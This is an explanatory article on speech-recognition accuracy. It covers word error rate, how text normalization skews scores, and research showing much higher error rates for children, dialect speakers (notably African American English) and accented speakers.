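# Speech Recognition Errors on Children, Dialect Speakers and Accented Speakers, and What They Show About Accuracy Claims

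## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. It produces video captions, takes dictation for medical records, and passes spoken requests to phone assistants. On clear recordings of adults reading aloud in a standard accent, current systems get nearly every word right. They make many more mistakes on children, on speakers of dialects such as African American English, and on some people speaking a language they learned later in life. A single accuracy figure averages over all the speakers in a test, so it can be high even when some of them get poor transcripts.

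### From sound wave to text

Speech reaches a microphone as a continuous wave, which a computer has to store as numbers. As Styler explains in the lecture *Sound, Computers, and ASR*, the computer does this by measuring the height of the wave many times a second. A common rate is 16,000 measurements a second. A word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, so the ten-word sentence "My daughter is going to start school in the autumn" takes roughly 2.5 seconds and becomes about 40,000 numbers.

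Most systems convert this list into acoustic features, a more compact description of the sound. The software cuts the recording into 25-millisecond slices, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes each slice's energy at each frequency. It then groups the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as the human ear spaces them and takes logarithms of the energies, because loudness is also logarithmic, according to the course slides for *HG4052 · Speech Synthesis & Recognition*. The example sentence is now about 250 columns of numbers, one per slice. Whisper, an OpenAI recognizer on which many later systems build, uses 128 frequency bands per column.

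A neural network called the encoder turns these columns into a shorter series of vectors, each representing a moment of sound in the context of the sounds around it. Whisper's encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds, or 125 for this sentence. A second network, the decoder, generates the text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece from the vectors and the text so far. The sound after "my" may fit both "daughter" and "doctor", and their probabilities depend on both the audio and which words tend to follow one another. Many systems keep several candidate sentences and choose the one with the best total score at the end.

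### Separate models, single networks and audio language models

Recognizers of the 1990s and 2000s divided this work among separately built parts, a design that Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) describe in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*. An acoustic model estimated how well each stretch of sound matched the basic speech sounds of the language. A pronunciation lexicon listed the sounds that make up each word. A language model estimated how likely a sequence of words was, whatever the recording contained: given "the dog jumped over the", to use an example from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, it might assign a 5% chance to "fence". For a recording X, the recognizer searched for the word sequence W with the highest value of

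P(X | W) × P(W),

where the acoustic model and lexicon supplied the first factor and the language model the second.

The acoustic model needed recordings with transcripts, which are expensive to make, while the language model needed only text. Developers trained the models separately, which *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes as a possible drawback, and people had to curate the lexicon by hand. However, the separation makes errors easier to trace. If a group of speakers is rare in the recordings, the acoustic model will match their sounds badly, and if their grammar is rare in the text, the language model will assign low probability to sentences they say.

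An end-to-end model replaces the separate parts with one neural network, which developers train on recordings paired with transcripts. In one version, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network outputs a letter or a blank for each moment of sound. The software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so s, blank, e, e, blank, e becomes "see". CTC computes each output without using the letters chosen before it. An encoder-decoder model uses the text it has already produced, so its decoder is a kind of language model, but it has learned only from the transcripts of its training audio. Developers therefore often add a separate language model. They rank each candidate text Y by log P(Y | X) + λ log P_LM(Y), where P_LM is the added model's probability and λ is a weight they tune.

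Training sets have become much larger. OpenAI trained the second version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech, 118,000 of them in languages other than English (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). It trained the third version on one million hours with loosely matched transcripts and four million hours with machine-generated transcripts (*ConvexLLM*, 2026).

Audio language models use a large language model (LLM), already trained on huge amounts of text, as the decoder. A small network called an adapter converts the encoder's vectors into a form the LLM can process alongside words. In the system described in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), the LLM receives 25 vectors for each second of sound, together with the instruction "Transcribe the speech into text." This design is now common among the most accurate systems. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav,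 Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the top ten systems for short English recordings on its public ranking as of March 2026, and at least six of them use an LLM as the decoder.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba released one such model family in October 2026. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), its developers trained the encoder on tens of millions of hours of audio, then trained the adapter and LLM on about 20 million more. The LLM's earlier text training helps it choose between words that sound alike. There was too much speech to transcribe by hand, so the encoder's labelled data used transcripts from older recognizers, including Whisper. In a later stage, the developers rebalanced the mix of languages and Chinese dialects and discarded any recording whose transcript differed by more than 30% from the output of a second recognizer. This removes bad transcripts,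 but it can also remove good transcripts of people whose speech the second recognizer handles badly. It is hard to say how many recordings of dialect or accented speakers are lost this way.

### Word error rate

To score a recognizer, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript, a human transcript of the same recording. Software lines up the two texts so that the fewest possible edits turn one into the other, and counts the edits. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. With N as the number of words in the reference transcript, the word error rate is

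WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose the example sentence comes out as "My doctor is going to start at school in autumn."

| Spoken | my | daughter | is | going | to | start | – | school | in | the | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | my | doctor | is | going | to | start | at | school | in | – | autumn |
| Error | | S | | | | | I | | | D | |

One substitution, one insertion and one deletion over ten spoken words give an error rate of (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The three errors count equally, although "doctor" changes who is starting school and the missing "the" doesn't affect the meaning. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. If someone says "the metrics", the outputs "metrics" and "the mets" both have an error rate of 50%, but only "metrics" keeps the meaning. Researchers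 have proposed measures that weight words by importance, but Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers have struggled to agree on one that suits every use.

The WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of insertions. If a person says "yes" in a noisy room and the system outputs "yes thank you for watching", it has inserted four words when only one was spoken, so the WER is 400%. Fluent text that nobody said is called a hallucination. *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for distant microphones, found that heavy noise made Whisper-type models hallucinate, with error rates above 100%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, since every spoken word counts as a deletion, so a hallucinating system can score worse than one that outputs nothing.

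Researchers can also choose how to average error rates across recordings, and the choice affects the result. If a system gets the only word in one recording wrong and all 99 words in another right, pooling the words gives 1 error in 100, or 1%, while averaging the two recordings' error rates, 100% and 0%, gives 50%. In an audit of six commercial services, Mei and colleagues got averages 4 to 9 percentage points higher when they gave every recording equal weight than when they pooled the words.

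A WER depends on both the system and the recordings used to test it. Jurafsky and Martin collect results from around 2023 and 2024 in which WERs for English range from 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks to 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, and the WER for Swahili is 51.2%. In March 2026, the lowest average WER on the Open ASR Leaderboard's short English recordings, which include audiobooks, meetings and speeches, was 5.42%.

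### Text normalization

Two correct transcripts of the same speech can differ in spelling, punctuation or the way they write numbers. Researchers therefore apply a set of rules, called text normalization, to make transcripts comparable before scoring. Typical rules for English put everything in lower case, remove punctuation, "um" and "uh", expand "I'm" to "I am", and make spelling consistently British or American.

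Each rule can change the score. Suppose a speaker says "My daughter is gonna start school in the autumn", which is nine words in the reference transcript, and the system outputs the same sentence with "going to" in place of "gonna". Without a rule for "gonna", the software counts one substitution and one insertion, so the WER is 2/9, or about 22%. A rule that treats "gonna" as "going to" reduces the WER to zero.

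Numbers are a particular problem because a correct transcript can be counted as wrong if it writes them differently from the reference. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) give an example in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, using the English text normalization rules that OpenAI published with Whisper. If the reference is "It's twelve twenty-five" and the system outputs "It's 12:25", the rules turn the reference into "it is 1225" and the output into "it is 12 25". The correct transcript then gets a word error rate of 66%. With a spoken list of five numbers, the rules fuse the reference into a single figure, and the correct output scores 500%.

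Rules for writing numbers also change N. The year 1984 is three words in English, one in German and six in French when spelled out, but always one when written in digits. When N is smaller, each remaining error raises the WER more. Kacprzak and Fraś compared two correct transcripts of the same Polish parliamentary speeches, one with numbers in words and one with digits, and found a WER of more than 2% between them. The WER fell to zero once they normalized the numbers in both.

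Differences of that size can change how systems rank. In the same study, a prompt that made Whisper spell out numbers also made its transcripts slightly worse. Yet when the Polish reference transcripts spelled out numbers and the scoring used no number rule, the prompted version had the lower error rate, 7.52% against 7.85% for the ordinary version. Mei and colleagues found that choices about how to treat stutters and repeated words can also reverse the order of commercial services in an audit.

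### Training data and the three groups of speakers

A system's training distribution is the mix of speakers, speech and recording conditions it learned from. A model trained only on LibriSpeech, a standard research collection, learned from volunteers reading out-of-copyright books aloud.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) means unlike either the data a system was trained on or the data it was tested on, and a careful writer says which. A small child telling a story in a noisy kitchen is OOD in both senses for a recognizer trained and tested on audiobooks. A system's design also affects how well it handles OOD speech. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Speech*, compared two ways of adding the same LLM to the same type of encoder. On test recordings from the same collection as the training data, keeping the largest LLM separate and combining its scores with the acoustic model's gave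 a WER of 5.73%, compared with 6.13% for building the LLM in. On the more varied Open ASR Leaderboard, the built-in version had the lower average WER, and its gains came mainly on recordings unlike the training data.

Subpopulation shift occurs when the groups in a system's training or test data appear in different proportions in real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recognizer has a WER of 5% on adults and 20% on children, and that adults speak 95% of the words in its test set. The reported average is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%, or 5.75%. If a school adopts the system and children speak 80% of the words there, the average becomes 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20%, or 17%, though the software and its WER on each group have not changed.

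Jurafsky and Martin write that children's speech and regional or ethnic dialects can be quite difficult for systems trained only on adults or on standard dialects. It is harder to say whether these speakers are still out-of-distribution for models trained on millions of hours of varied audio. Children, dialect speakers and accented speakers are overlapping groups.

Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which shifts the energy of their speech to higher frequencies, and their pronunciation and grammar are still developing.

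A second-language accent is the pronunciation of someone speaking a language learned after their first. Speakers often carry over sound patterns from their first language. Spanish, for instance, lacks the vowel contrast between "ship" and "sheep", so a native Spanish speaker may pronounce the two words alike. The same person's English grammar may be entirely standard.

A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or community shares, with its own pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. Most of its speakers grew up with it. The "standard" dialect has that status because schools and publishers favor it, not because it is more regular. African American English (AAE), which some papers call AAVE, is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many African Americans. Its speakers can leave out the verb "be" where standard English allows a contraction. For example, "he a pastor", a phrase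 from the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues studied, corresponds to "he's a pastor". Speakers can't drop the verb at the end of "yes, he is", where standard English doesn't allow the contraction either.

"He a pastor" is therefore a correct sentence of AAE, and a faithful transcript keeps it as spoken. A recognizer that outputs "he's a pastor" has made one error in three words, a WER of 33%. If the human transcriber had written "he's a pastor" in the reference transcript, the scoring software would count one error in the faithful output and none in the altered one.

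## Why children's speech is misrecognized, and how often

Recognizers trained mainly on adults make more mistakes on children, partly because children have shorter vocal tracts, pronounce words less consistently, hesitate more and use grammar that is rare in adult transcripts. These differences cause errors at different stages of recognition.

### From a child's voice to a wrong word

When a person speaks, the vocal folds vibrate and produce a buzz. The vocal tract, the space between the vocal folds and the lips, strengthens some frequencies of the buzz more than others. These are called formants. Moving the tongue and lips shifts them, and the lowest two or three largely determine which vowel a listener hears.

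Formants also depend on size. For a neutral vowel, like the first sound in "about", the vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, with formants at

F_n = (2n − 1) × c / (4L),

where n is 1 for the lowest formant, 2 for the next and so on, c is the speed of sound in warm, moist air (about 350 metres per second), and L is the length of the tract. A man's vocal tract is about 17.5 centimetres long, which gives formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A young child's is more like 12 centimetres, which gives about 730, 2,190 and 3,650 Hz for the same vowel.

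The encoder learned to match patterns of energy to speech sounds mostly from voices with lower formants than a child's. A child's formants for one vowel can therefore lie where an adult's would for another. Adult training data covers a range of vocal tract lengths, since women's are shorter than men's, but a five-year-old's is outside that range.

High pitch makes the formants harder to locate. The buzz from the vocal folds has energy only at multiples of their vibration rate, which is about 120 Hz for a man and perhaps 300 Hz for a young child. The child's voice therefore has energy at 300, 600 and 900 Hz but very little at 730 Hz, where the lowest formant lies. The man's voice has energy every 120 Hz, which marks the position of each formant much more closely.

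Children are also still learning to control the tongue and lips, so the same word can come out differently each time. When the sounds are unclear, the decoder relies more on which words usually go together, and it can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who said "he was searching for him everywhere". The recognizer transcribed this as "they were shouting for him everywhere", getting three of the six words wrong.

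Children who are learning to read break words off, spell them out and swap one word for another. A decoder trained on ordinary text tends to output ordinary words instead. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a child read the Dutch word "schrapen" (to scrape) as "schrappen" (to delete), and the recognizer output "schrapen". The recognizer's error counts as one wrong word, and in a reading test it would also hide the child's mistake from the teacher.

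Developing grammar can lead to the same kind of correction. A young child may say "I falled down", applying the regular past tense to an irregular verb. "I fell down" is far more common in the decoder's training transcripts, so the decoder may output that instead, getting one of the three words wrong. Young children also often give very short answers, and a recording of a single word has no surrounding words for the decoder to use as context.

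The places where children talk can also make their speech harder to recognize. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which children under three wear a recorder at home. These recordings pick up televisions, kitchen appliances, and clothes rubbing against the microphone. In one collection, 7.5% of the speech overlapped with someone else's. Li and colleagues expect noise-removal software trained on adults to treat most infant sounds as noise unless researchers adapt it.

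More child speech in the training data would help with several of these problems, but researchers have little of it. *CHILDES-Aligned* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main English collections. CMU Kids has 9 hours of children reading sentences, OGI Kids has about 75 hours, and My Science Tutor (MyST) has roughly 197 transcribed hours of pupils talking to a tutor. The second version of Whisper was trained on more than 2,000 times as much speech as these three collections combined. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, think Whisper's training speech probably came mainly from adults. Many other collections of child speech are private, partly because of ethical rules on recording children.

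### Age, short recordings and the other causes

A child's body, pronunciation and vocabulary all develop with age, so simply comparing age groups can't separate their effects. In *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025) tried to separate them with causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would happen if one factor changed and the others did not. They considered six factors: age, gender, pronunciation, word difficulty, background noise and the number of words in the recording.

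The researchers began by drawing a diagram of which factors affect which. In their diagram, age affects errors directly and also through pronunciation, and difficult words make pronunciation worse. They then estimated the average causal effect (ACE) of each factor on each type of error. For a factor X with two values, 0 and 1, this is

ACE = P(error | do(X = 1)) − P(error | do(X = 0)).

Here "do" means the calculation is about what would happen if someone set the factor to that value, rather than a comparison of children who happen to differ in it.

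Pronunciation was the hardest factor to measure. For each speech sound a child was supposed to produce, a separate speech model computed the probability of each possible sound. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intended sound's probability to the highest probability, so it is zero if the intended sound is the best match and negative otherwise. But the model may give a correct sound a low score because the voice is a child's, and some of the effect of anatomy would then be counted as an effect of pronunciation.

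Singh and colleagues used two collections of recordings. CSLU Kids, also called OGI Kids, has recordings of about 1,100 American children from kindergarten (ages 5 to 6) to grade 10 (ages 15 to 16). The researchers used only its scripted words and sentences, and left out recordings that contained anything besides the target words. MyST has recordings of 1,371 pupils in grades 3 to 5. It doesn't give each child's age or gender, so the causal analysis covers only CSLU Kids.

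The researchers first tested four models without fine-tuning them on children's speech. Whisper did best, with a WER of 21.6% on MyST and 26.3% on CSLU Kids. All four models were small by current standards. The Whisper version tested had 244 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the large version has 1,550 million. The table gives the tested version's errors per 100 words spoken on CSLU Kids, by school grade.

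| Grade | WER (%) | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 84.6 | 34.8 | 2.4 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 22.4 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 14.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 18.7 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 30.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 26.3 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 22.0 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
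| 10 | 22.4 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

Whisper's word error rate (WER) falls from 84.6% in kindergarten to 17.5% in grade 4. More than half of the kindergarten errors are insertions, or words the children didn't say. Whisper inserts 47 of these for every 100 words spoken in kindergarten, compared with 2 in grade 4. The other three models have kindergarten error rates of 67%, 72% and 122%. Even if someone could pick the best of the four transcripts for every recording, the kindergarten error rate would be 42.5%.

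The WER jumps again in grade 6, which looks odd if older children are easier to transcribe. Singh and colleagues attribute the jump to the prompts, because children above grade 5 read a different set that consisted mainly of single words. The deletion rate, which is zero in every grade from 6 to 10, fits this explanation. If a recording contains one word and the system outputs any word, the scoring software can count a substitution but not a deletion.

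In the causal analysis, the number of words in the recording and the child's age had the largest effects in all four models. For Whisper's substitutions, the estimated effect was −5.10 for the number of words, −3.25 for age, −1.25 for pronunciation, −1.21 for the clarity of the recording and 0.62 for gender. A negative number means errors fall as the factor rises. Difficult words affected pronunciation more than age did.

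These estimates may not hold beyond CSLU Kids. The diagram has no link between age and the number of words, although the older children in this collection mostly read single words. Because single words are harder to transcribe, omitting this link may make the benefit of age look smaller than it is. The researchers also treat age as a measure of physical development, but children's reading improves over the same years. They acknowledge that their choice of factors and links is partly subjective and that they used only one dataset.

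Results from Tay and colleagues support the finding about short recordings. They tested seven widely used systems, several much larger than the models above, on English YouTube recordings of fewer than six words. The WERs ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. The speakers were not specifically children, so a child who gives one-word answers faces this problem in addition to the others.

### WildASR: seven systems on children, older adults and accents

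WildASR, the benchmark Tay and colleagues built for these tests, dates from March 2026. It tests one kind of difficulty at a time in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, whereas most test sets give one average for a mixture of difficulties. One part adds echo, distance, telephone compression, noise or distortion to clear recordings. Another covers short utterances, speech that cuts off midway, and switching between languages. The third covers children, older adults and speakers with accents, but only in English and Chinese, because good recordings of children and elderly people are scarce in Japanese and Korean.

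All the recordings are of real people. The English child speech comes from two public collections, and the Chinese child speech comes from children aged 3 to 5. The English-speaking older adults are 50 or over. The researchers removed noisy recordings and checked the transcripts by hand. They tested two OpenAI models (Whisper Large V3 and GPT-4o Transcribe), two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro), Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1. The table shows error rates in percent. The Chinese figures are character error rates, which are calculated like the WER but count characters instead of words.

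| System | Children, English | Children, Chinese | Older adults, English | Older adults, Chinese | Accents, English | Accents, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.2 | 55.3 | 0.7 | 41.4 | 3.0 | 62.5 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 21.7 | 52.0 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 4.1 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1 | 58.6 | 1.8 | 52.6 | 5.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.7 | 23.4 | 1.5 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Nova 2 | 27.4 | 54.4 | 2.9 | 51.6 | 6.6 | 59.2 |
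| Scribe V1 | 29.3 | 65.1 | 0.8 | 42.3 | 2.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 29.4 | 39.9 | 1.1 | 36.0 | 2.6 | 40.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rate on English-speaking children, 18.2%, compared with 3.0% on English accents. The seven systems averaged 25.4% on the children, about six times their average of 4.1% on a standard English set of read sentences.

Accuracy on one group was a poor guide to accuracy on another. Scribe V1 and GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest error rates on English accents and the highest on English-speaking children. A school that chose Scribe V1 for its 2.2% error rate on accents would get a rate on these children 11 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's.

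Tay and colleagues describe the English accents in the accent column as non-native, but 12.4% of the set is Canadian and 12.1% is Australian, and most English speakers in those countries grew up with the language. The Chinese accent set consists of regional varieties of Mandarin, not second-language accents. The English result for older adults is also weak evidence about the very old, since the group includes people in their fifties.

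In Chinese, six of the seven systems had error rates of around 34% or more on every group. The exception, Qwen2-Audio, comes from a Chinese company, and the researchers suggest that its training data covered Chinese more broadly. Some of the Chinese rates also vary widely with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instruction in ten different wordings, the standard deviation of its error rate on Chinese children was 46.1 percentage points, so the 58.6% in the table could have been very different with another prompt. On the English groups, the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points.

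The samples are small. WildASR has 300 recordings of English-speaking children, totaling less than half an hour, and 1,000 of Chinese children. That is enough to show that error rates on children are several times higher, but a gap of two or three points between systems could be chance. The children's ages also matter. Singh and colleagues found that WER more than halved between kindergarten and grade 1.

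### Real voices, synthetic voices and human listeners

Tay and colleagues tested whether synthetic speech could replace recordings of children by using a speech generator, Qwen3-TTS, to produce child speech from the recordings' transcripts. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real children, so testing it only on the synthetic speech would have underestimated its error rate almost sixfold.

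Both versions in this comparison contain the same words, so vocabulary and grammar can't explain the 18-point gap. The researchers listened to the synthetic recordings and found that they reproduced broad features such as a child's pitch, but not the hesitations and unsteady articulation. This suggests that high pitch alone does little to reduce a large model's accuracy, and that the way children deliver words matters more. However, the researchers report this comparison for only one recognizer, and real recordings also contain room noise that synthetic ones lack.

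Another possibility is that the recordings are too unclear for anyone to transcribe. Independent annotators transcribed samples from the benchmark, in random order and without identifying labels, and their average error rate was 4.7%. That is far below the systems' rates, but it is an average over all of WildASR, including telephone speech and adult speakers, so it doesn't show how well people transcribe the children.

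People do find some child speech ambiguous when they judge individual sounds. *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models detect mispronounced sounds. As a check, trained annotators relabeled 100 random recordings from CMU Kids. Measured against the original labels, they scored 66 out of 100 on F1, which falls both when annotators miss errors and when they mark errors that aren't there. The best model scored 55 on the full collection. Judging single sounds is harder than recognizing words, because a listener can understand "wabbit" without deciding which sound the child made. Still, if trained people disagree this often about what a child pronounced, some of the "errors" in any test on young children probably come from the reference transcript.

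### Reading aloud and conversation

The error rate depends heavily on the speaking task and the recording conditions. Lathouwers and colleagues tested nine recognizers on two sets of Dutch recordings. In the first, children aged 7 to 11 read aloud, mostly short sentences, with almost no background noise. In the second, third-graders who were still learning to read said mostly single words, with classroom-like noise and microphones of varying quality. The large version of Whisper, without fine-tuning, had a word error rate of 16.9% on the first set and 77.6% on the second.

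Because the second set differs in noise, reading skill and length, the study can't show which matters most. One wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong, which inflates the WER on single words. But Whisper also got 46% of the characters wrong, so most of its errors were not minor. Fine-tuning on about eight hours of Dutch child speech reduced the WER to 5.5% on the quiet recordings, though some children may have been in both the training and test sets. The best result on the noisy recordings was still 70.4%. The study has no adult comparison because the researchers could not find a suitable set of adults learning to read.

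Conversations between a child and an adult offer a better comparison, because both people speak in the same room on the same recording. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of Whisper on two collections of such conversations to transcribe the words and label who said them. In the first, children aged 3 to 5 play and tell stories with parents, clinicians or researchers. The error rate was 48.4% for the children and 19.8% for the adults. The second contains interviews from a standard autism assessment with children aged 3 to 13, about half of whom received an autism diagnosis. The error rate was 35.0% for the children and 8.4% for the adults. These figures count words credited to the wrong speaker as errors, so they are somewhat higher than an ordinary WER.

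Shared recording conditions therefore can't explain most of the gap, although a child may sit further from the microphone or turn away from it more often. Age also had less effect in the interviews than in the school recordings. Among children with few signs of autism, the error rate was 33.3% for those aged 8 or under and 32.8% for older ones. Among those with severe signs, it was 42.0% for the younger group and 38.8% for the older one. These two groups had only 22 and 20 sessions, but the pattern suggests that a speech or developmental condition can affect error rates more than a few years' difference in age.

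Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChildVox*, found a similar difference between settings. Their fine-tuned large Whisper had a WER of 14.8% on pupils talking to a science tutor and 40.2% on interviews from the same autism assessment. They also found an error specific to audio language models, which is summarizing speech instead of transcribing it. When one pupil explained that an electromagnet would be impossible without electricity, because electricity gives it its magnetism, Audio Flamingo 3 output the incorrect summary "The electromagnet is not working."

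### Newer recognizers

The newest of the seven systems in WildASR is Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues published results on four collections of English child speech for Whisper and two open models that Nvidia released in 2025, Parakeet and Canary. The table shows each model's WER, in percent, without fine-tuning.

| Collection | What the children do | Whisper | Parakeet | Canary |
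|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyST | talk to a science tutor | 12.8 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| CMU Kids | read sentences aloud | 16.3 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Redmond Sentence Recall | repeat 16 set sentences | 25.2 | 24.7 | 28.9 |
| OGI Kids | read words, sentences and digits | 69.3 | 18.3 | 18.6 |

On the first three collections, the three models have similar WERs, which vary much more by collection than by model. Whisper's 69.3% on OGI Kids stands out, and it is far above the 26.3% that Singh and colleagues measured with a small Whisper on their selection from the same recordings. The scoring may be part of the reason. OGI Kids contains strings of spoken digits, and Zheng and colleagues used Whisper's text normalization rules, which can count correctly transcribed numbers as errors. They don't break the errors down by type of prompt, so this is a guess.

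Commercial systems are harder to test on children because the licences of many speech collections restrict sharing. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-Audio-1.5, which are newer than the Google and OpenAI models in WildASR, on adults speaking English as a second language. Gemini's F1 score for detecting mispronounced sounds was 25, compared with 42 for human annotators on a sample of 100 recordings. Shi's team left both models out of their test on CMU Kids because of its licence. Feng and colleagues compared Google's models with their own on only five public datasets, to avoid sending restricted recordings to an outside company. These restrictions protect the children recorded, but they also make it harder for independent researchers to check the systems that schools and clinics are most likely to buy.

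## Errors on African American English and regional dialects

Speech recognizers make errors on adults who speak a non-standard dialect because their variety of English differs from the varieties common in the training data. Most of the reasons why recognizers fail on children don't apply to these speakers, who have full-sized vocal tracts and a settled grammar. The dialects can differ in sounds, grammar or vocabulary, and researchers disagree about how much each matters.

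Linguists noticed the problem well before the current systems existed. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) cites 2017 studies in which Google and Bing speech products did worse on Scottish English and Southern US English. A 2020 study of African American English made the problem widely known.

### The 2020 audit of five commercial systems

Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews through the speech-to-text services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The recordings of 73 Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public archive of interviews that linguists recorded to study speech. The recordings of 42 white speakers came from a similar archive, Voices of California.

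The researchers cut out snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. Since age and gender also affect error rates, they selected snippets so that the two groups had nearly the same mix of ages, genders and snippet lengths. This left 2,141 snippets per group and 19.8 hours of audio in total.

The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with WERs of 27% and 15%. Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%, possibly because it transcribed speech as it arrived instead of waiting for the end of the snippet. Black men had the highest WER, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

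The gap between Black and white speakers was wider for unusable transcripts than for average error rates. Koenecke and colleagues treated a snippet as unusable if its WER, averaged over the five services, was above 50%. They found that 23% of the Black speakers' snippets were unusable, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1, while the ratio of the average error rates is less than 2 to 1. When one group's error rates are generally higher, many more of its snippets exceed any fixed limit.

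The error rate also varied among Black speakers. To find out why, the researchers calculated a dialect density measure (DDM) for each snippet, which is the number of AAE features divided by the number of words. For example, a speaker from Princeville, North Carolina, said "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The speaker dropped the final consonant of "at", began "that" with a "d" sound, weakened the "r" in "Enterprise", left the plural "-s" off "name", and used "done" to mark a completed action. Five features in 13 words give a density of 0.38.

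A linguist scored 150 snippets this way, 50 from each of the three places where the Black speakers lived. The table shows the average density alongside the median WER and the type of recording.

| Site | Speakers | Recording | Dialect density | Median WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | cassette, 2004 | 0.19 | 38 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | digital, 2016 | 0.088 | 31 |
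| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | digital, 2016 | 0.047 | 20 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | digital, 2014 | not measured | 18 |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | digital, 2017 | not measured | 15 |

Error rates were higher for speakers who used African American English (AAE) features more often. Black speakers in Rochester, who used few AAE features, got transcripts nearly as accurate as those of white speakers in Sacramento. Men used more AAE features than women, which fits their higher error rate. But the groups are small, and Koenecke and colleagues warn that the differences between cities may be specific to the people sampled.

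### Why the audit blamed pronunciation

Recognizers of that period generally had separate acoustic and language models, and Koenecke and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in each.

The researchers first checked vocabulary, because a recognizer can't output a word that isn't on its list. They collected every word that each service had produced in their tests and found that these included 98% to 99% of the words spoken by each group.

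They then tested how predictable the two groups' sentences were. The usual measure is perplexity, which is

exp( −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs from the second word to the last and P is the probability that the language model gives each word after the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words each time. The companies don't publish their language models, so the researchers used three public ones. With all three, the Black speakers' snippets were more predictable on average. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model, perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

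Part of the reason is that the Black speakers used fewer different words, 5,651 compared with 6,280. Sentences with an AAE grammatical feature were much harder to predict. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". "Where they from?" had a perplexity of 570, compared with 20 for its Standard English equivalent.

The most direct evidence came from phrases that both groups happened to say, such as "and then a lot of the". The researchers found 206 pairs in which one speaker from each group, of the same gender and about the same age, said the same five to eight words. The table gives the WER on these phrases in percent.

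| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28 | 12 |
| IBM | 21 | 10 |
| Amazon | 18 | 8 |
| Google | 17 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 7 |

Because the words were identical, the researchers concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, which were probably trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

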